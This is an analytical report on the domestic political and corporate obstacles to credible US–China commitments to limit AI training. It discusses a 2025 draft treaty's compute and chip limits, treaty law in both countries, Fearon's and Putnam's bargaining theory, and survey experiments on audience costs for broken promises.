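# Can the United States and China Make Credible Commitments to Limit AI? The Domestic Political and Corporate Obstacles

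## What an AI restraint commitment is and who would have to keep it

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so proposals to limit those systems by international agreement usually start with these two governments. Any such agreement would consist of restraint commitments, which are promises by a government or firm not to build, train or deploy AI beyond a stated limit. A commitment's credibility is how likely the other side thinks it is to be kept, so even a sincere government can lack credibility.

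Both governments could prefer mutual limits to a race and still not sign them, because each has to consider what happens if it stops and the other doesn't. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one or both would later gain by breaking it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guessed that if the United States paused and China did not, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Whether the other side stays stopped also depends on people other than the leaders who make the deal, including the next president, the legislature, the ministries and the chief executives.

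By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Their leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government had accepted a binding limit on what its companies may train or deploy.

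### What the two sides could limit

Of the things a commitment could limit, training compute is the easiest to measure. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and engineers measure a training run's total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A government could instead promise not to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Such a promise would address the danger directly, but nobody can reliably predict before a training run what the resulting model will be able to do. Limits on automated AI research would restrict the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Limits on deployment would allow a model to exist but restrict who may use it, or for what purpose.

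Outsiders can detect some of these activities much more easily than others. The size and power draw of a very large data centre are hard to hide, but a team using an existing model to improve the next one looks to an outsider like any other customer of the same data centre.

The treaty text that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is a useful example because it gives specific numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They wrote the text to show what a halt would take, and they concede that the political will for one did not exist. The United States and China would be the founding members of the treaty's Executive Council. Other states could join the agreement, and perhaps the council. The council would act only by consensus, and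 each member could veto the technical body that coordinates inspections.

The proposal would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its training code and data for review, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training below 10²² would be unrestricted. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP would cover further training of existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the proposal would limit frontier labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable models, to less compute than they were already using when it appeared. The technical body could grant exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

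The chip rules exist to make the training rules checkable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a facility that the government had declared, and each government would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. The limit is 16 because that many H100s, running at half their peak speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody who stayed under the chip limit could therefore reach the monitored range but would find a banned run impractical.

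Compute ceilings become less effective over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that once took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They therefore propose also banning research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips.

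These restrictions would all apply to companies. OpenAI or DeepSeek could keep its chips and continue running its existing models. But its government would have to make it cancel larger training runs, accept continuous monitoring of its data centres, give 14 days' notice before moving chips and abandon whole lines of research. Researchers might have to answer questions from the rival government's officials. Each government would also need a domestic agency that could punish violators, and laws authorising it to do so.

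The draft's lightest limits are on deployment, and they are now out of date. Scher and colleagues left the use of existing models mostly alone because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Models have become far more capable since. Scher and colleagues accept that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, the rules must cover its use as well as its training, and they expect controls on use to be more invasive. A deal negotiated now would probably have to include a commitment to limit use, which is harder to make.

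### How the United States can bind itself

An American president who wanted to make such a promise would have four instruments to choose from.

| Instrument | Who approves it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting; the president then ratifies | Presidents have withdrawn without a Senate vote, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether they may |
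| Congressional-executive agreement | Simple majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiation | Presidents claim the power to withdraw and some scholars dispute it; any statute behind the agreement stands until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, on the president's own authority | The president |
| Political commitment | The president, or often a single department | Either government, at any time, without breaking a legal duty |

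The first three bind the United States under international law. A political commitment, such as a joint statement or pledge, creates no legal duty, though it can still carry moral and political incentives to comply (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2022), which draws on two databases holding more than 3,000 such arrangements, finds that they increasingly overshadow both treaties and binding executive agreements in American practice. For most of their history, no statute required the executive branch to report nonbinding agreements to Congress or publish them, and recent legislation has closed only part of that gap.

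A treaty is more formal, but signing one does not settle its terms. The Senate can attach reservations and other conditions to its consent, and Mulligan notes that the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. China could agree on a text with American negotiators, only for the Senate to change the terms.

Many treaty provisions are not "self-executing", which means that they bind the United States internationally but its courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. A promise to restrain private companies would almost certainly need such a law. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which Congress passed an implementation act in 1998. So an AI treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate and also a House majority for the implementing law. A congressional-executive agreement has the advantage of doing both jobs in one bill. A sole executive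 agreement may or may not have the force of a federal statute, depending on the authority behind it, so a president who used one might have to rely on existing laws for the power to stop a training run.

Congress can also override a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement inside the United States by passing a later statute, according to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. The country would then be in breach of its duty to the other party, so judges try hard to read the statute and the agreement as compatible. But if the statute is clear enough, American companies follow it instead of the agreement.

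### Who would answer for China

China also has a formal procedure for treaties, but the Communist Party has authority over the state bodies that carry it out. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify or abrogate the important ones. Party leaders choose the state's senior officials and settle major questions before any state body votes. Ratification is therefore much easier in Beijing than in Washington. Withdrawal is too, because the leaders who can push a treaty through the Standing Committee can also push through its abrogation.

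The difficulty arises at lower levels, where Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) identifies many bodies with some authority over AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, algorithms and data, and generative AI services must complete its filing and registration process. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and computing infrastructure, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and the public security and state security ministries cover cybercrime and intelligence. Party commissions oversee parts of this system. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is above the Cyberspace Administration, and the Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates the large state-backed programs.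 The military has a separate chain of command under the Central Military Commission.

The Foreign Ministry would probably do much of the talking, but it cannot direct any of the powerful bodies. A Chinese diplomat's signature is credible only if the top leadership has already decided to make those bodies comply.

The Chinese organisations that would have to carry out a commitment are mostly private firms. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is a listed company, and Moonshot AI is a venture-backed start-up. State-supported institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory also do serious work, but a Chinese restraint commitment, like an American one, would largely be a promise about how businesses will behave when they want to build the AI systems it restricts.

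Neither country has the agency that the 2025 draft would require. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both systems, meaning that the skill to test advanced models and the power to stop them belong to different people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary arrangements with the labs but does not license them. China's nearest equivalent is a network of institutes with no regulatory power of its own. Neither government is powerless, though. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. This shows that Washington can act quickly against a single company's product, but it is weaker evidence that Washington could enforce a general limit for ten years.

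### Open exit, weak enforcement and hidden cheating

A rival judging whether a restraint commitment will hold must consider three ways it could fail, and evidence about one is often little help in assessing the others.

In an open exit, a government announces that it is leaving, or stops complying and doesn't hide it. Inspectors can't stop a new president from withdrawing this way. The 2025 draft would let a party leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard arms control formula that lets the departing party judge whether the condition is met. During those 12 months, that party would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters, which a government that has decided to race seems unlikely to do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite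 sanctions. They mention stronger measures that their draft omits, including switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

Weak enforcement occurs when a government means to comply, or at least has not told anyone to cheat, but its companies, agencies or local officials break the limit anyway. Even a diligent government would struggle to enforce the draft, because its legal threshold is 16 chips. According to the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 would be hard to find.

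In hidden cheating, a government runs or knowingly shelters a covert program, meaning work that breaks a commitment and is hidden from the other parties. The usual remedy is verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The draft provides for satellites, resident inspectors, asylum for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections of suspected sites with access within 24 hours. But a challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, whose only founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would itself look suspicious, and each country would keep its own intelligence services. However, the draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, and a covert program would most naturally be placed in military and intelligence data centres.

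From outside, the last two can look identical. Suppose American intelligence finds 200 undeclared chips in a warehouse in Guizhou. A local firm may have evaded the register, or Beijing may have put the chips there. Washington should demand better policing if a firm was responsible, but it might sensibly prepare to leave the agreement if the state was. A government known for sloppy enforcement therefore also gives its rival reason to wonder whether the sloppiness is cover for cheating by the state.

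Small doubts also add up over time. If a rival puts the chance of each of the three failures at 5% a year (an invented figure) and treats them as independent, it gives the promise an 86% chance of surviving its first year and a 21% chance of surviving ten. The 2025 draft has no expiry date, and its authors think the halt might have to last for decades.

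## Theory: when a government's promise is worth believing

Most of the theory about why governments can't rely on each other's promises comes from the study of war. War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that fight would both have been better off agreeing to the same outcome beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops them. Sometimes each side hides how strong or determined it is. In other cases they face a commitment problem, because no higher authority can enforce the settlement both would prefer.

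Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often solve this kind of problem by punishing a cheat the next time they meet, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate.

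Whether AI puts governments in the same position depends on what they think the winner of a race would get. If Washington and Beijing both agreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would gain from winning in secret, and each would mainly need assurance that the other agreed too. But if either government thinks the first to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, the two are much more like the gunslingers. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

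A commitment problem can arise even if the two governments understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a shift in power causes the problem. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values next year at 90% of this year, so the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only 20% from next year on, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1.

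Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining state (half of 10, minus 1). If it waits, the rising state can give it everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could then get by fighting, which is 1 (a fifth of 10, minus 1), or 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the declining state attacks. Both states would have preferred an even split for ever, which would have given the declining state 5, but the rising state could not commit to keeping that split after it became stronger.

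A government whose labs were about to pull far ahead in AI would have the same problem. Even if it sincerely promised not to exploit its lead, its rival would still have to consider whether it would keep that promise once it was ahead.

Compute is also hard to bargain over because it is a source of future bargaining power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns thought he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both wanted to avoid. If the United States relaxed its chip export controls in return for Chinese restraint, the chips would similarly make it easier for China to break the deal. But according to Fearon, this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible concession causes a sudden large change in one side's strength. Washington could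 therefore release chips in small batches, each after a period of compliance. That would work less well if a little extra compute could produce a jump in capability.

### Deals that must also pass at home

Fearon deliberately treated each state as a single actor. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) described negotiation as a "two-level game" in which leaders bargain both with foreigners and with their own legislators, agencies and interest groups. Putnam defined a side's "win-set" as the agreements that would win enough support at home. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

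Putnam counts as ratification any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out a deal, so the idea also applies to countries without free elections. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. In the United States, those ratifying an AI agreement would include senators and the companies whose cooperation inspectors need. In China, they would include the ministries and military bodies that the Foreign Ministry cannot direct.

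Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. Defection is voluntary when a government could keep its word but decides to cheat, and involuntary when the leader wants to keep the promise but can't deliver. For example, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. In the mid-1980s, German officials feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to cut its budget deficit, however sincerely the president promised to. Putnam adds that a leader who has chosen to cheat can blame domestic opponents.

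A small win-set does have one advantage, because negotiators gain power when they are visibly unable to make concessions. Putnam credits the economist Thomas Schelling with this observation. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly told the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

The drawback is that fewer deals can pass. Suppose the Senate would accept an AI treaty only if inspectors could visit at least 50 Chinese data centres, and Beijing would allow visits to at most 60. Any number from 50 to 60 would do. If senators become more suspicious and insist on 58, the president can use that to get a better treaty. If they insist on 61, there is no treaty. Schelling himself warned that the tactic could cause a stalemate. And even if the president gets the 58, Beijing will have learned during the talks how little support the agreement has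 in Washington.

Putnam's main case is more encouraging. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, while President Carter promised to raise American oil prices to world levels. West Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter did, so he could have taken the benefit and done nothing, but he kept his promise. The negotiators had worried much more about whether he could deliver than about whether he would cheat. But a broken promise on oil prices would have done West Germany and Japan limited harm, whereas a government that stopped training advanced AI while its rival secretly continued might lose far more.

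### How likely must compliance be?

The size of that loss determines how credible a promise must be. Suppose a government gains R from mutual restraint, loses L if it restrains itself while the other side cheats, and gets 0 from racing. If the other side complies with probability p, restraint has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)L. Restraint is therefore better than racing when p is greater than L/(L + R).

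If R is 10 and L is 40, p must exceed 0.8. If early warning lets the cheated side resume its own work before it falls far behind, L might drop to 5, and p would then only have to exceed one third.

If, for example, the winner of each of the next two US presidential elections has a 30% chance of repudiating the deal, the deal has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of surviving both. That is well below the 0.8 threshold but well above the threshold of one third. The lower threshold applies if Beijing has time to react, because a new president who leaves an agreement normally does so publicly. An American promise with roughly even odds of being kept could therefore still be worth accepting.

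Hidden cheating is much worse than open exit because the victim keeps to the limit while the rival moves ahead. In the election example, the chance of failure was 51%. If every failure is an open exit with warning, restraint is worth 2.35 (0.49 × 10 minus 0.51 × 5). Each percentage point that moves from open exit to hidden cheating reduces this value by 0.35, so restraint stops being worthwhile once hidden cheating makes up about 7 of the 51 points. With these numbers, Beijing could tolerate a 44% chance that a future president would openly leave the agreement, together with at most about a 7% chance of a covert American program.

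The result depends heavily on the invented payoffs. People may disagree most about the value of racing, which is set to 0 here. Someone who thinks the race is dangerous enough to be worth −20 should choose restraint whenever p exceeds 0.4, even with no early warning and L still at 40. This is one reason people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic will accept agreements that others consider too unreliable.

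The calculation also treats a deal that ends after the first election as a complete failure, although it would have delivered several years of restraint, so it undervalues promises that end openly. But it also leaves out what a government might gain by cheating, the temptation that traps the gunslingers.

Notice of withdrawal also helps the other government only if it can use the time. The 12 months' notice in the 2025 draft is twice as long as Scher and colleagues guessed a Chinese company might need to catch up with a paused United States. But the notice would help much less if the departing government had already spent a year preparing in secret. To restart quickly, the other government would also need chips, staff and code in reserve, and keeping those ready could look like preparing to withdraw. Measures that reduce L for one government may therefore reduce p for the other.

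### Can leaders tie their own hands?

Leaders could try to make their promises harder to break instead of preparing for a broken promise. The best-known theory of how to do this concerns audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public threat or promise. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate.

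The argument starts from the fact that crises take place in public. A leader who makes a threat and then retreats looks worse at home than one who conceded at the start, and retreating does more political damage the longer the confrontation continues. Leaders who don't intend to fight therefore have a reason not to make threats, so the other side can treat a threat as evidence of resolve. A threat can also lead someone who would have conceded before making it to prefer fighting afterward. The opponent backs down if it sees this in time, but if both leaders have already committed themselves in this way, they may end up in a war over something neither originally thought worth fighting for.

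Fearon expected democratic leaders to be better at making believable threats because they cannot control whether voters punish them. A dictator who can stay in office after an embarrassing retreat has less to lose, so his threats should be less believable. If the same were true of promises, an American president would have a way to bind himself that a Chinese leader lacked.

It isn't clear that the theory works even for threats. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any evidence that audience costs mattered much. Leaders preferred vague threats that left them a way out. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier statements. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing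 to carry out a threat.

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, accepts the basic mechanism but rejects the claim that democracies have a general advantage. She argues that senior officials, as well as voters, can punish a leader if they are able and willing to act together, if they disapprove of backing down, and if foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable. For example, Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not personally control. Most of them kept their jobs afterwards, so they had little to fear from his fall.

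To test this, Weeks used records of military disputes between 1946 and 1999 and compared how often states targeted by different kinds of government responded with military action. A target should be less likely to resist a credible threat. After adjusting for factors such as military strength and geography, she estimated that targets resisted democracies and single-party states about 27% of the time. The figure was 48% for "personalist" regimes, in which one leader dominates the ruling group, and 44% for new democracies. Resistance is only an indirect sign of disbelief, but the results fit poorly with a simple division between democracies and dictatorships.

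Weeks wrote before Xi Jinping came to power, so she does not classify him. Her main criteria for a personalist regime are whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether high office depends on the leader's favour. China in the 2000s looked more like her single-party type, with leaders who retired on a rough schedule and factions that bargained over senior posts. Xi has since had the presidential term limit abolished, taken a third term as party leader, filled the top party body with allies and purged generals he had promoted. These moves put China much closer to the personalist type. The party remains a large organisation with its own rules, so "hybrid" may be a better label, but Weeks groups hybrids that have a personalist element with personalist regimes.

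Senior officials may still be able to restrain Xi in ways outsiders cannot see, but this would add little to his credibility in Washington, because under the theory a check makes a promise credible only if foreigners know about it.

The two governments therefore have roughly opposite weaknesses. An American president may be unable to get a deal ratified, or a successor may abandon it. Xi could get almost any deal approved at the top, but nobody in China could reliably punish him for breaking it. He might still keep a promise for years because he thought it served China's interests. For an agreement meant to last decades, Washington would also have to guess what Xi's successor would want.

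### From threats to promises of restraint

Audience costs might still help if they applied to long-term promises as well as crisis threats. Weeks thinks they could, since a domestic audience might punish a leader for breaking a promise not to invade a neighbour. But her data cover only threats and uses of force, and she leaves the credibility of treaty promises to later research.

A leader who makes a threat in a crisis is usually still in office when the time comes to carry it out, but an AI agreement could outlast several presidents. The president who ends it may have campaigned against it, in which case voters would hardly punish that president for inconsistency and might instead punish a decision to keep the agreement.

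A leader who abandons a threat can look weak, but one who leaves an AI agreement to catch up with China may look strong. If Snyder and Borghard are right that people judge the policy itself, a public that wants to race will forgive the broken promise. Snyder and Borghard also describe leaders escaping their threats by arguing that an opponent's action wasn't covered or that circumstances have changed. A leader could use the same kind of argument to leave a treaty that allows withdrawal after "extraordinary events."

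Finally, an audience can't punish cheating it doesn't know about. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) ties audience costs to whether citizens can learn how good their government's policy is, either from politicians with their own motives or from media that may be biased. Neither source might reveal a covert AI program for years, and China has no opposition party or free press to expose one. Audience costs are therefore likely to be weakest against hidden cheating, where the other side has the most to lose.

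## Survey experiments: do publics punish leaders who break agreements?

Audience costs are hard to detect in real crises, because a leader who expects voters to punish a retreat will usually avoid making the threat. Political scientists have therefore turned to survey experiments. They describe an invented crisis, vary what the president says and does in it, and ask people whether they approve. Because each respondent reads a randomly chosen version, the researchers can attribute a gap in approval to the change in the story.

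Later experiments follow the design of *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007). Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The neighbour got no help in either version, but the empty threat reduced approval of the president by about 16 percentage points, and 72% of respondents put their disapproval down to the president saying one thing and doing another.

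A penalty of that size might still be too small to change what a president does, if keeping the promise is even less popular. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) surveyed 2,500 registered voters during the 2008 election campaign and measured presidential approval for every way a crisis could end. A president who promised to protect the smaller country and then abandoned it had 24% approval, against 35% for one who stayed out from the start. Approval was 40% for a president who kept the promise, lost more than 4,000 troops and failed to drive the invader out, and 55% for one who won the war with the same losses. So a president who had made a specific threat and cared only about approval would do better to fight and lose than to back down.

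The wording of the threat mattered too. In a separate experiment with 10,400 people, 40% approved of a president who stayed out. Approval was 25% if the president had first said that the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion, and 16% if the president had said that the military would protect the smaller country. If promises of restraint work the same way, a president would lose more approval by breaking a promised ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP than by breaking a pledge to develop AI responsibly, but it would also be harder to get a president to agree to the ceiling.

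### Promises not to act

An AI limit is a promise to hold back rather than a threat to act, so the closest parallel is an experiment by Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?* They recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some respondents read about a president who threatened to intervene and then didn't. Others read about one who promised to stay out and then sent troops. In some versions, the president cited new information to explain the reversal, and military experts agreed with the change.

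| What the president finally did | Had said so from the start | Reversed without explanation | Reversed citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | 51% approve | 29% | 65% |
| Sent troops | 53% approve | 41% | 51% |

The final policy is the same within each row, so the differences across a row come from the reversal. Leaders lost 22 points for breaking the threat and 12 for breaking the promise to stay out.

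Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the second penalty was smaller. People may have heard "the United States will stay out" as "will stay out for now". They were also somewhat more likely to assume that a president who sent troops after promising not to had learned something new, even when the story didn't mention it. A written treaty with a numerical limit would leave less room for the first interpretation, but the second reason would apply just as well to AI.

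Even the 12-point penalty for breaking a promise to stay out may not be real. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again penalised a president who failed to carry out a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had been consistent. The original sample was young (86% were under 44), which may have affected the size of the penalty, although Levy and colleagues got similar results when they analysed subgroups. With one result of 12 points and another of roughly zero, it would be unwise to count on much public anger over a broken promise of restraint.

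### The excuse of new information

The last column of the table shows a bigger problem for anyone relying on audience costs. Citing new information erased the penalty for sending troops, and it made a president who abandoned a threat more popular than one who had never made it. Levy and colleagues borrowed this part of the design from Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), who had similarly found that 39% approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, compared with 33% for one who stayed out all along, although that difference could have been due to chance.

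Not every excuse works. When Trager and Vavreck had the president say afterwards that force was not in the country's interests and that diplomacy would be used instead, the penalty did not shrink. But *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf 2019), an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that both Donald Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the penalty by calling the retreat "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this. New intelligence and the backing of experts probably make a better excuse than the president's opinion, because they suggest that a sensible person would have changed course.

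A president who wanted to leave an AI agreement could make an obvious excuse of this kind by saying that American intelligence had found China cheating. Voters couldn't check the claim, and much of the evidence would be secret. The excuse would be weaker if inspectors whom Americans trusted had just reported that China was complying. Verification might therefore help hold the president, as well as China, to the agreement, though none of these experiments tested a president whose new information was publicly disputed.

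### Do voters care about the promise or the policy?

The basic experiment is also hard to interpret. Someone who wanted the president to fight, or who dislikes threats, will disapprove of a president who threatens force and then does nothing, whether or not they care about broken promises. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tried to separate these reactions from disapproval of the broken promise itself, using an international agreement instead of a military threat.

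In a survey experiment in May and June 2012, Americans judged a politician's decision about new trade barriers. Everyone read arguments for and against the barriers, but only some read that the barriers would break earlier international agreements. Respondents also gave their views on free trade. Across the whole sample, learning about the broken agreement significantly reduced approval, as audience-cost theory predicts. But almost all of this effect came from people with no opinion on trade. Those who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted much less.

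Chaudoin's findings suggest that a treaty would add little to the opposition a leader faces from people with strong views on its subject. Supporters of AI limits would oppose a withdrawal anyway, and opponents would welcome it. That leaves people without a settled view, whom the broken promise might sway. There may be many of them, since few voters have thought about compute ceilings, but their number would probably shrink once the political parties had spent a year arguing over a treaty.

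In a follow-up experiment, Chaudoin gave respondents different reasons to oppose a policy that violated a treaty. The risk of foreign retaliation and the importance of the rule of law both moved opinion more than inconsistency did. In an earlier experiment by Tomz, which Chaudoin describes, people told that an embargo on Burma would violate international law were 17% more likely to oppose it. Defenders of an AI agreement might therefore do better to warn that China would restart its training runs than to complain that the president had broken a promise. That warning would be most persuasive if China kept the means to restart quickly.

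If policy views matter this much, polls on AI limits should be a better guide than polls on keeping promises. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. This shows strong support for regulation at home, but respondents weren't choosing whether to keep a limit that China might be breaking. Someone who wants slower AI could still oppose the United States slowing down alone. Pollsters would measure support for an agreement much better if they gave respondents a probability that China was cheating, such as one in five, and an estimate of how soon inspectors would notice.

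### Hawks, doves and who signs the deal

It also matters which president makes the promise. According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because a president known for hostility to communism could open relations with Beijing without looking weak. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested this idea in a series of survey experiments and found that hawkish leaders are better placed at home than doves to begin reconciling with a foreign enemy.

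The usual explanation is that voters learn more from a leader who acts out of character. If a dove proposes a deal with China, centrists can't tell whether the deal is good or the president simply tends to favor deals. If a hawk proposes the same deal, they are more likely to think that circumstances justify it.

Trager and Vavreck found that 65% of independent voters disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out of a conflict, compared with 23% for a Republican. Those figures come from only 47 people, so the exact gap is unreliable. Their larger experiment gives firmer evidence about Congress. Support from congressional Republicans raised approval of a Democratic president who stayed out by 9 points, while support from congressional Democrats raised approval of a Republican who did the same by only 2.

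A president with a reputation for toughness on China would thus probably find it easier to win support for an AI agreement, and a Democratic president would benefit from the backing of some Republican senators. This helps get an agreement approved but doesn't make it last, and a hawk needs less of an excuse to leave. The reputation that reassures Americans may also worry Beijing, which could reasonably wonder why a lifelong opponent had suddenly offered restraint.

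### Experiments in China

Chinese citizens can't vote Xi Jinping out, but their disapproval could still make backing down uncomfortable. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China about territorial disputes for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans did. But they approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed. The government could also raise approval of restraint by presenting it as a step towards future success.

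Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, looked for ways the Chinese government could calm the public during a crisis. Their experiment, run in China in 2015, described a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The results suggest that leaders could make concessions easier by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's peaceful identity, accepting United Nations mediation, or stressing what war would cost the economy. American military threats, by contrast, may make the public more hostile.

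Several of these arguments would easily apply to AI limits. Beijing could present a limit as the act of a peaceful and responsible power, or say that an uncontrolled race would harm China's development. These arguments would be harder to make if Washington had just threatened China, so American pressure for an agreement could make it harder for Chinese leaders to accept one. But Beijing's ability to justify a concession also makes its promise less credible, because it could probably justify leaving a treaty too.

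Chinese leaders have a reason to exaggerate how much public opinion constrains them. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* observes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, although the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling opinion. Popular anger can still be a useful signal. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Chubb (2026) studies the 2012 confrontation with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. He argues that a wave of online nationalism drew attention to China's threats, while the state's visible management of it reassured foreigners that the threats were conditional. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion in international conflicts, however, warns against exaggerating the state's influence over opinion, because citizens weigh the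 conflict for themselves and may stop supporting a hawkish policy.

All this evidence concerns anger at foreigners. Such anger would help Beijing show that it won't back down in a dispute, but would do little to show that it will keep its data centres below a limit. Nationalists might cheer if the government broke an AI agreement with the United States.

### What a Chinese survey answer means

Respondents in China may also be afraid to criticise the government, but this does little damage to an experiment if they are equally cautious whether the government keeps or breaks the agreement. Suppose 70% of people truly approve when the government keeps an agreement and 50% when it breaks one. If a fifth of those who disapprove claim to approve, the reported figures are 76% and 60%, so the true penalty of 20 points is measured as 16.

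The distortion is much greater if people become more cautious when the story makes the government look bad. If half of the disapproving respondents hide their view in the broken-agreement version, and still only a fifth do in the other, reported approval is 75% in the first and 76% in the second, a measured penalty of only one percentage point. So if a Chinese experiment finds no punishment for breaking an agreement, people may not care, or they may care but not say so.

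Censorship also affects real audience costs. An experimenter tells respondents that the government broke its word, but the Chinese press might not report it. Potter and Baum (2010), like Slantchev, tie audience costs to the media, and argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that the theory requires a free press. A Chinese survey can at most measure how people would react to news they may never receive. Washington should therefore give little weight to Chinese public opinion as a guarantee of compliance, even if a future survey finds strong disapproval of cheating.

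### From invasions to training runs

Bearce and Cook (2015) write that scholars have extended audience-cost arguments well beyond military crises, but they describe the experimental evidence on how individuals react as somewhat mixed. Most of that evidence still comes from scenarios in which one country invades another. An invasion is easy to picture, and everyone can see whether the president sent troops. The public can't see a training run that exceeds a limit by a factor of three, and the violation is hard to explain, so the reaction to a broken AI agreement could be weaker than any in these experiments. It could also be stronger if people believed the limit was keeping them alive.

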